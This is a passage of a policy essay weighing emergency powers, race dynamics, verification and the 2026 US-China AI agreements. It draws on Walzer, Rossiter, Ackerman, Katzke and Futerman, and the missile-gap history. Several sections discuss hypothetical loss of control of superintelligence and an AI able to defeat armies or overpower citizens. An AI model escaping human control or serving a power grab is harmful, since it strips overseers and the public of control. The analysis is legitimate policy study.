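The political philosopher Michael Walzer set a stricter test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that a state may break even the rule against deliberately killing innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of the gravest kind. His example is the British bombing of German cities. He thinks it was justified early in the war, when Britain had no other way of striking Germany and a Nazi victory seemed both close and immeasurably evil. Most of the bombing came after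 the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, when in his view Britain no longer had that justification.

If its premises are true, the case for exceptional powers is strong on the gravity of the danger. The gravest danger, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, would be as bad as anything Walzer had in mind. But it is still a forecast, because nobody has proven that leading in AI would make such a dictatorship possible.

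The case is weaker on whether the threat is imminent. Britain was losing the war in 1940, while the United States is ahead in the AI race in late 2026. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that he did not know what China's leaders intended, and that they had probably not yet grasped how much AGI would matter.

Aschenbrenner has a good reply, drawn from the early weeks of the Covid pandemic. When a danger grows exponentially, a government that waits until everyone can see it will act too late. Walzer doesn't always require strict imminence either. He allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. Aschenbrenner can make a fair case that waiting is risky, and the case is stronger now than in 2024, since Amodei reports that AI has begun to speed up its own development. This acceleration brings powerful AI closer,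 but it has so far happened mainly in American companies, so it doesn't show that a Chinese victory is close.

Walzer's test may also be too strict for some of these measures. Vetting researchers does far less harm than bombing cities, so a government needs much less justification for it. The full test becomes relevant when a government wants to act without any oversight from its courts or legislature.

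### Who declares it and who ends it

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, was far friendlier to emergency government. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) studied ancient Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that democracies sometimes need emergency government to survive. He would even accept "the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". He attached eleven conditions, and the seven below are the most useful for judging Aschenbrenner's project.

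| Rossiter's condition | How the project does |
|---|---|
| The powers are indispensable | Partly met. Companies probably can't keep out a determined state alone, but Aschenbrenner says they could fix many weaknesses themselves |
| Those who will hold the powers do not declare the emergency | Met if Congress creates the project by law, which he thinks likely but doesn't require |
| The government provides for an ending at the start | Not met. He gives no date and no test |
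| Those who hold the powers do not decide when they end | Not addressed |
| Someone answers for every act | Doubtful. Senators could question officials, but only about what they had learned |
| The measures have no permanent effects | Not met. The AI would still exist, and the government would keep its military uses |
| Life returns to normal afterwards | Partly met. Companies would go back to civilian products |

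American law already falls short on two of these conditions, because the president holds the emergency powers and usually decides when they begin and end. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president alone declares a national emergency and can renew it every year. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto that vote, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

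The condition on permanent effects is harder to satisfy with AI than with most emergency measures. A government can release prisoners and lift a curfew, but it is unlikely to delete the most powerful weapon it has ever had. Even if every special power lapsed on schedule, the executive would keep the surveillance and military tools it gained during the emergency.

### A race without an armistice

Civil wars and invasions end with events that outsiders can recognise, such as a surrender. A lead in AI, however, can disappear at any time, so a government has to keep renewing it. A country that is behind faces an obvious emergency, one that is level might win with one more push, and one that is ahead might be caught if it relaxes. Officials could therefore cite any measurement of the gap as a reason to keep their powers. Anthropic objects to the word "race" on the grounds that this contest has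 no finish line, which also counts against emergency powers that are supposed to last until someone wins.

The earlier formula shows why duration matters. Suppose emergency powers carry a chance h each year that officials will use them to escape accountability for good. After n years the loss of accountability is

b = s(1 − (1 − h)ⁿ).

With s = 0.9 as before and an invented h of 4%, b is about 0.07 after two years, which is within the limit of 0.0875 for a country that will probably lead anyway. A third year raises b to about 0.10, over that limit. A country that will probably lose has a limit of 0.175 and would stay within it for five years but not six. Without an end date, b keeps rising towards s, and the loss approaches the one that "by any means" involves from the start. This calculation assumes that the gain from the powers is fixed. If they became more useful every year, a longer emergency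 might be worthwhile.

The best reply is that the dangerous part of the race may be short. Aschenbrenner has in mind a critical period that starts when AI can automate AI research and lasts until the leading democracies have defences against what it invents. He expects civilian development to resume "once the initial peril has passed". A legislature could pass a law in advance under which, for example, the powers begin only when an independent testing body finds that AI is doing most of the work of building its successors, and expire 18 months later whatever has happened. Rome similarly limited its dictators to six months.

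A time limit answers much of the objection, provided the law sets a calendar date. If the powers last until the world is stable, the people who hold them will decide what counts as stable. But Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to stop other countries from building superintelligence, by force if necessary, and that job would not be finished after 18 months, or perhaps ever. A time limit could work for merging laboratories or monitoring their staff, but policing the rest of the world would need permanent institutions and ordinary law.

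Walzer did accept one permanent supreme emergency, which he thought nuclear deterrence had created, and he believed states could live with it while they looked for a way out. Deterrence is horrific, but it left legislatures and courts in place to look for one. Permanent emergency powers at home would weaken the institutions that have to end the emergency.

### Votes that get harder

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed a way to make emergency powers expire. Under his plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the powers for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman would also give opposition politicians control of the committees that oversee the emergency.

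This reverses the burden in current law. If every member of the House of Representatives voted, 88 of the 435 could eventually end an emergency by refusing to renew it, whereas today a president with the support of just over a third of either house can keep one going. An 18-month critical period would need about six renewals, each with 80% of the vote. That is possible if the danger is obvious to both parties, but very unlikely if only the president's supporters see it.

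Large majorities can still judge badly. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the House passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66 (84%). Ackerman is counting on fear to fade after an attack, but in an AI race each new Chinese model could revive it. His scheme also depends on legislators having the facts. If the executive controls what they learn about the AI and about the rival, it can frighten them into renewing. A fifth of the members could also make the opposite mistake and end a project when it was most needed. This risk is easier to accept if the ordinary law that takes over already includes good security and some control over the companies.

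In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron warns that talk of balancing security against liberty hides whose liberty is at stake. Most people who favour a security measure expect to lose little by it, because the burden falls on a minority. In the AI race, that minority would include researchers who couldn't leave their jobs freely, and probably foreign-born scientists above all. The earlier formula has this fault because it treats accountability as a single number, which cannot show who lost it.

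Waldron also points out that when citizens lose liberty, the state gains power over them, and that power threatens their security too. Even someone who cares only about safety has to weigh that threat. Giving up liberty doesn't automatically make people safer. The government has to show that the particular measure works, because frightened people may want to see something given up whether or not it protects them. Posner and Vermeule can reply that governments must choose even when the evidence is poor. That is true when a decision is urgent, but supporters of an AI project have been making their case since 2024 and have had time to say which powers they need, what each would prevent and who would lose by it.

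## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about who should build the most powerful AI, but both think democracy will be safer if a democracy builds it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race itself would destroy that safety. They accept their opponents' premises and try to show that a different conclusion follows. They claim that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes three disasters more likely: a war between great powers, an AI that nobody controls, and the end of democracy in the country that wins. They don't need to prove that superintelligence is near or that it will be hard to control.

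The argument that racing defeats its own purpose shares two premises with the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage. This requires AI that can defeat nuclear deterrence and a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care most about their own survival. If China's government didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, it would have no reason to race, and the United States would have nobody to beat.

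### War before anyone wins

If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to stop it. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional missiles, might look less dangerous than letting the Americans finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. China might not realise what was happening, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but its construction, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave no time for the careful safety work that a lead is supposed to allow.

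Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the research, it keeps up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner's guarded site would make theft harder, but it would also expose more of the project to a single strike.

This argument is weakest when a rival hasn't yet seen the point of building superintelligence. A government might then want to build it quickly, in case the rival becomes interested later. But an open race would probably alert the rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

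Rendall and colleagues are also less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over a data center that has done no visible harm. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Miscalculation seems a more likely cause of war than a planned strike. Because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, both sides might enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win.

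### An AI that nobody controls

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, but they argue that the risk is greater if AI would give a country a decisive advantage, for two reasons. A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. And the sudden leap that makes the advantage decisive would leave engineers little time to replace control methods that had worked only on weaker systems. A race also adds pressure to move staff and computing power from safety to capabilities.

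Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) calls Amodei's entente strategy a delusion. Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He therefore calls the race to build it a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

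Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give a numerical safety guarantee, as the builders of nuclear reactors must. Countries would adopt these standards out of self-interest, as they did with standards for medicines and aircraft, and later align them with those of other countries.

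This plan is attractive because it doesn't require the United States to trust China at the start. But it convinces only people who are nearly certain that control will fail. A reader who replied to the essay thought the crux was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei puts the chance of such rule far higher than most people who worry about AI. Tool AI has also become harder to separate from the kind Tegmark fears, since the models that write software for customers now help build their own successors. A safety standard would therefore have to cover how companies use their models internally as well as what they sell.

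### The same advantage at home

Katzke and Futerman's argument about democracy matters most here. Only a few people would control the first superintelligence: a company, a project leader or some part of the national security establishment. By assumption, their system could defeat any foreign army, so it would also give them a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would survive only through the goodwill and competence of the people in control.

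This inference could fail in two places. First, an advantage abroad doesn't always work at home. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but no president could have used them to govern Americans. An AI that could only find submarines would be just as little use for governing. But superintelligence is general, so a system able to plan a war could also read citizens' messages, choose whom to arrest and direct the drones. The inference is therefore strong for superintelligence and weaker for specialised military AI.

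Second, control of AI doesn't have to rest with so few people. A law could require several branches of government to approve important uses of AI, or give courts and legislators capable systems of their own. Engineers could also try to build an AI that refuses unlawful orders. Katzke and Futerman think it would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. But people would have to agree on those principles and test whether the AI followed them, which would take lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers. A race leaves little time for this work, and secrecy excludes many of the people who should do it.

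Katzke and Futerman go too far when they conclude that democracy would probably not survive an American victory. They have shown that a few people could seize power, but not that they would try. Still, everyone who later controlled the AI system would have the same opportunity.

In the earlier formula, s, the chance that a leading democracy stays accountable, did not depend on how powerful AI turns out to be. If Katzke and Futerman are right, more decisive AI lowers s as well as r, the chance that freedom survives a rival's lead. Suppose r falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and s from 0.9 to 0.5. With w at 0.7 and a at 0.1, the limit on how much accountability a measure may sacrifice falls from 0.0875 to about 0.056, so believing that AI is more powerful would justify smaller sacrifices.

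But in this example s is still ten times r, so anyone who had to choose between an American and a Chinese superintelligence should prefer the American one. The danger at home counts against racing only if there is a third option, in which neither country builds superintelligence.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational American government builds superintelligence despite the risk. Its officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as disastrous, so they go ahead. A treaty that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse their decision, even if they remained just as selfish.

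The general version is a game in which each side either restrains itself or races. One side's payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that expects its rival to race does better to race too, because racing then earns it 1 and holding back earns 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. A side that races alone earns only 2, less than it would from mutual restraint, because it still risks an attack, loss of control and a coup.

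The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* lists the numbers in a confusing order. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it gives 2 to a side that holds back while its rival races, and 0 to the rival. Restraint would then always be best, and there would be no dilemma. But the paper says a side should race if its rival does, so the order given above must be the intended one.

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better if

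10p > 1 + p, so p > 1/9.

A government would need to be only about 11% confident in its rival. But this depends heavily on the zero for restraint alone. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that for a state, being at an enemy's mercy is the worst possible outcome. If it costs 90, restraint is better only if

10p − 90(1 − p) > 1 + p, so p > 91/99,

or about 92%. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" fits the first calculation much better than the second.

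They could reply that a race between two such governments would also be terrible, so its payoff should be far below 1. The table below shows how the answer changes. All the numbers are illustrative.

| View of the race | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being left behind is slightly worse than racing | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
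| Being left behind is a disaster | 10 | 2 | 1 | −90 | 92% |
| A two-sided race is nearly as bad | 10 | 2 | −80 | −90 | 56% |
| Winning is also very dangerous | 10 | −40 | −80 | −90 | 17% |
| Tegmark's suicide race | 10 | −90 | −90 | −90 | Almost none |

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mostly about which row is right. Someone who fears Chinese domination but expects the race to go fairly well belongs in the second row and needs very strong evidence that China is complying. In Tegmark's row, a government loses nothing by restraining itself even if its rival races, because everyone is then doomed whether or not it joins the race.

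The table leaves out the possibility that a government might prefer winning to mutual restraint. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" may suggest to Beijing that Washington does prefer winning. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each side would want to cheat even if it were certain the other was complying. Inspectors could report the cheating, but the treaty would also need penalties severe enough to deter it. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states want security rather than supremacy.

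### What verification would have to do

Verification means ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement. Suppose American officials are 70% confident that China is complying, and inspectors would detect a secret project with probability d. If the inspectors find nothing, and never raise false alarms, confidence rises to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − d)).

Reaching 92% requires d to be about 0.8, or about 0.91 if officials start out only 50% confident. Inspection can therefore make restraint sensible even for people who greatly fear being left behind, but only if d is high. False alarms would also have to be rare, because a single one could start the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

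Arms treaties are uncommon even though arms races are expensive. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attribute this to the difficulty of inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn its other military secrets. This is easiest when military and civilian uses look different and the technology is not yet part of a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all of it.

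They think superintelligence would pass both. A project would need huge new data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in chips could supply more evidence. They also think both sides would be afraid of restarting the race, which would deter most cheating without threats to bomb data centres.

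Events since 2024 have weakened this argument. It fits a separate government project, like the one Aschenbrenner proposed, better than the present industry, in which the most capable models are also commercial products. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are answering customers or training a new model. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself, which is full of commercial and military secrets. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A treaty based on counting chips might work for some years and then fail.

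Verification would also be less reliable in China. Chinese officials can learn a lot about American AI from newspapers, lawsuits and employees who resign in protest, while American officials have few such sources in China. This is a good reason for American caution, but locking down the American laboratories would remove much of what could reassure China. If researchers worked under guard and couldn't leave freely, Chinese officials would struggle to tell whether a project was paused or active. Secrecy that hides a project from voters can therefore also make an agreement with China harder to reach.

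Sharing safety research requires much less trust, because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't perfect, because a method for making AI more obedient might also make it more useful as a weapon.

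### A large advantage that isn't decisive

Many people who want democracies to lead can answer that none of this applies to them, because they expect AI to give its owner a large advantage but not an overwhelming one. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Others think spying would soon erase any lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that their argument doesn't apply to a country that only wants to stay ahead in technology generally.

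This reply is sound, but it weakens the case for exceptional means. If nuclear powers could still defend themselves against the leader, freedom would be more likely to survive a Chinese lead, so the earlier formula would justify only smaller sacrifices. Supporters of emergency powers who call the advantage modest when they discuss the risks of racing can't consistently call it total when they ask for those powers.

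A reasonable middle position is that AI would let China coerce Taiwan or damage American infrastructure but not rule the world. In that case, the danger of a preventive strike is smaller, and the danger of losing control of AI may be too. The danger at home shrinks much less, because an AI that couldn't defeat a nuclear-armed state could still overpower citizens who have no comparable AI.

### Whether a lead makes a deal possible

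Like Anthropic, Aschenbrenner thinks a healthy American lead would let Washington negotiate from a position of strength. The game partly supports this. If the United States leads by eight months and would discover Chinese cheating within four, it still has time to respond. It might then lose 10 rather than 90 if it held back alone, and it would need to be about 58% confident, rather than 92%, that China would hold back too.

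A larger American lead makes a treaty safer for the United States but more dangerous for China, which may never catch up if the United States cheats, yet both countries must agree to the treaty. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and would then either accept its terms or lose to it with an acceptable level of harm. They doubt that the Trump administration would use its advantage to set up a safety regime in any case.

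In September, Amodei proposed limiting any slowdown to what the American lead allows, then seeking global coordination. China's public response was hostile. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang, a scholar of American affairs at Fudan University, said AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what it would accept in private.

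According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the 2026 talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They had an obvious motive for saying so, and the United States was still ahead. But if they were even partly right, a shrinking lead did more than a large one to start negotiations, which contradicts Aschenbrenner's theory.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

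Trump and Xi had discussed limits on AI earlier in the year but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first written results.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The texts agree closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Both announce a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

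These commitments are real but small. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but the quoted passages contain no promise to do either.

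On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met at their summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the commitment would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

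The promise would also be very hard to verify. An outsider can't see whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or approved it in half a second. To check, China and the United States would have to open their command systems to each other's inspectors, and that kind of exposure is what makes arms treaties rare. The two countries could also disagree about what counts as "major."

The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before its summit with China, but at least in this case, tougher controls didn't stop the two governments from talking. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed on basic limits for AI safety. The summit didn't settle the dispute over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

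Beijing and Washington can therefore agree on some things about AI, but neither has promised to slow its development or to admit inspectors. A hotline may prevent an accident from becoming a war, but it gives officials little reason to think that their rival has stopped racing.

### Evidence that would settle it

A trial could answer much of the question about verification. American and Chinese engineers could agree on what inspectors may see, and each country could then hide harmless training runs among ordinary data-centre work. The results would matter to a government that was 70% confident the other side was complying and put the harm of being left behind at 90. If inspectors found about 80% of the hidden runs, and did so before a cheat could have overtaken the other side, a later inspection that found no violations could make that government confident enough to accept restraint. If they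 found only half, the same clean inspection would raise its confidence to 82%, which isn't enough. The two countries could start with a few sites and without promising to slow down.

The trial would not show how bad it is to be left behind, which depends on whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. Governments will keep much of the evidence on that question secret. Outsiders could more easily judge the next written agreement. It would be real progress if the incident channel gained a list of events that each side must report, and much greater progress if either government let the other's inspectors into one data centre.

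## The case that the race story serves its tellers, tested on policy documents

Katzke and Futerman take each government's fear of the other as given. Other critics ask who spread that fear in Washington and what they gained by it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced the history of the race story in *When the chips are down* (2026). They argue that companies and officials have used the race to win contracts, subsidies and freedom from regulation, while misunderstanding what China wants. Liu summarised their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an earlier paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

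### What the race has bought

In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American companies soon began to cite the threat. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive was giving similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

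These dates don't prove that the warnings won the contracts, since both companies also had products the Pentagon wanted. A story about Sam Altman is more damaging. According to a New Yorker report that Liu retells, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

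Later campaigns were about laws. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to make companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". The same year, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

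People also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America wins, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Biden's officials mostly took winning to mean reaching AGI first, but David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, took it to mean a world that runs on American technology. People who share a goal can honestly disagree about how to reach it, but Anthropic and Nvidia each define winning in a way that requires the policy their business needs.

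Some people who tell the story seem to believe it. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials were unusually blunt about China in private and described every move as a way to stop China from getting to AI first. Background talks with reporters are still a kind of publicity, but officials who thought the race was only a slogan had little reason to stress it more in private. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) gives a less cynical explanation, finding that officials and policy commentators came to see AI as a security matter because the same systems have civilian and military uses.

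The critics have financial ties too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that Liu says shaped Biden's policy. Liu discloses this, and the article is, if anything, more credible because it criticises its funder's other projects.

### Trading rules for speed

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) asks whether deregulation would help to win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and has a post at Yale, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce. Taken literally, this belief is the "by any means" version of the argument applied to safety rules. Abiri thinks the belief depends on three false assumptions.

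One claim in the argument for racing is that a lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months, so a country that permanently drops a safety rule gets only a temporary advantage. But Epoch AI measured the gap in months and found that it never closed. Although each American lead was short, American companies kept renewing it, and a country that can do that may find it worthwhile to gain a month.

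Another claim is that rules slow innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Two successful companies are weak evidence, but Abiri cites better evidence in the footnotes, a review in which Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. AI rules could still hurt competitiveness more than environmental rules do, because a delay of a few months matters more when a model is out of date within a year.

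Abiri's best argument is against the third assumption, that deregulation makes a country safer. A model that helps an amateur make a dangerous virus threatens Americans no matter who built the model, and American companies that skip safety checks may hand that help to America's enemies. The argument holds whether the lead is two months or two years. But it supports only some rules, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection against theft. It doesn't support a law against biased hiring software, which needs a different defence.

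NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues instead that China gains from restraint, because it is behind in models and hardware and so benefits from slowing everyone else down. It also expects Americans to obey any treaty while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that its own members do not. This is a serious objection to an unverified treaty but a weaker one to a domestic rule, since testing an American model for its ability to design viruses protects Americans whether or not China does the same.

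### What China is trying to do

Liu's evidence about China comes largely from Chinese planning documents. The AI+ Initiative, the national strategy that Beijing published in 2025, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main aim is to spread AI through existing industries to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that countries adopt over decades rather than weapons that one country gets first.

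A government can leave a secret project out of its published plans, so its spending is better evidence of whether one exists. A state project to build AGI along American lines would need to pool China's computing power, and Liu found no concerted effort to do so. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in its private funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that if compute and the race to AGI were all that counted, the United States would hold "the decisive advantage".

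There is also evidence on the other side. The 2017 plan set a target of world leadership, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must be at the forefront of AI research and hold the high ground in its core technologies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the eventual goal.

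If official silence about AGI means that a government isn't racing to build it, then the Trump administration might not be racing either, although American companies plainly are. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real AGI race is mostly between American companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and considers both barely controlled. Ferguson's description fits the evidence better, because Chinese companies are only months behind and are trying to catch up.

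The AI+ evidence counts against the claim that Beijing is running a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. China could still gain the advantage through faster adoption, as Anthropic fears. But if China is competing mainly on adoption, the United States gains little by dropping safety tests on its most advanced models, and might gain more by helping hospitals and factories use the models it already has.

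What Americans say about a race may also change what China does. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates the effect Rendall and colleagues fear.

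### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's strength before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop forecast 500 Soviet missiles in 1960 and 1,000 in 1961, against 30 and 70 American ones. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, gave a similar warning that month and used the "missile gap" as an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American intelligence agencies made lower but still alarming forecasts. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

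On 21 September 1961 the agencies sharply reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers able to fire at the United States, and they expected little increase in the following months. Historians later put the true figure at about four. The United States had several dozen, as well as missile submarines and a much larger bomber force, so the gap was in America's favour.

Several of the people who spread the alarm about a missile gap stood to gain from it. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the Democrats wanted the presidency. Senator Stuart Symington got some of his figures from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. But self-interest doesn't explain the whole mistake. Soviet rockets had reached orbit first, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts couldn't see how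 many missiles had been built, so they estimated from what the factories could produce, until satellite photographs allowed them to correct their estimates.

The parallel doesn't work for claims about the quality of Chinese models. Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, and the tests put the United States ahead. The parallel works much better for claims about hidden Chinese efforts, such as Altman's claim that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", which outsiders couldn't check and which came with a request for money.

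The missile gap also shows that a policy can outlast its justification. Kennedy's officials knew by the autumn of 1961 that the gap didn't exist, but the government still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. There were other arguments for building them, and by then the programme had supporters in Congress, the Air Force and industry. A law that weakens oversight because of a Chinese threat could survive in the same way unless it has an end date.

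### What governments put in writing

Adverts and speeches show how people use the race to persuade, but official texts are better evidence of what a government will give up for it.

The earliest text in the table below is the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Biden's main text was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Trump's White House texts begin with *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) and *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), an order against state AI laws. In one week of June 2026, the White House added *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on frontier models, and *National Security Presidential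 Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a military and intelligence memorandum.

The details of the three bills in Congress come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan serves as a contrast.

| Text | What it calls for | Checks it removes or weakens | Limits it sets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's final report, March 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with AI companies, tighter controls on chip-making equipment | None directly | Privacy and civil-liberties reviews; human control of nuclear weapons | Advice only; the commission closed in 2021 |
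| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Faster military and intelligence use of AI, more computing power, easier entry for foreign experts | Speeds up permits and purchasing | Forbidden uses, yearly lists of high-impact uses, whistleblower protection | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Less regulation, faster adoption, more American AI abroad | Federal rules that slow AI; state rules, through funding | Accepts "prudent" state laws; supports safety research and testing | Current policy, not a law |
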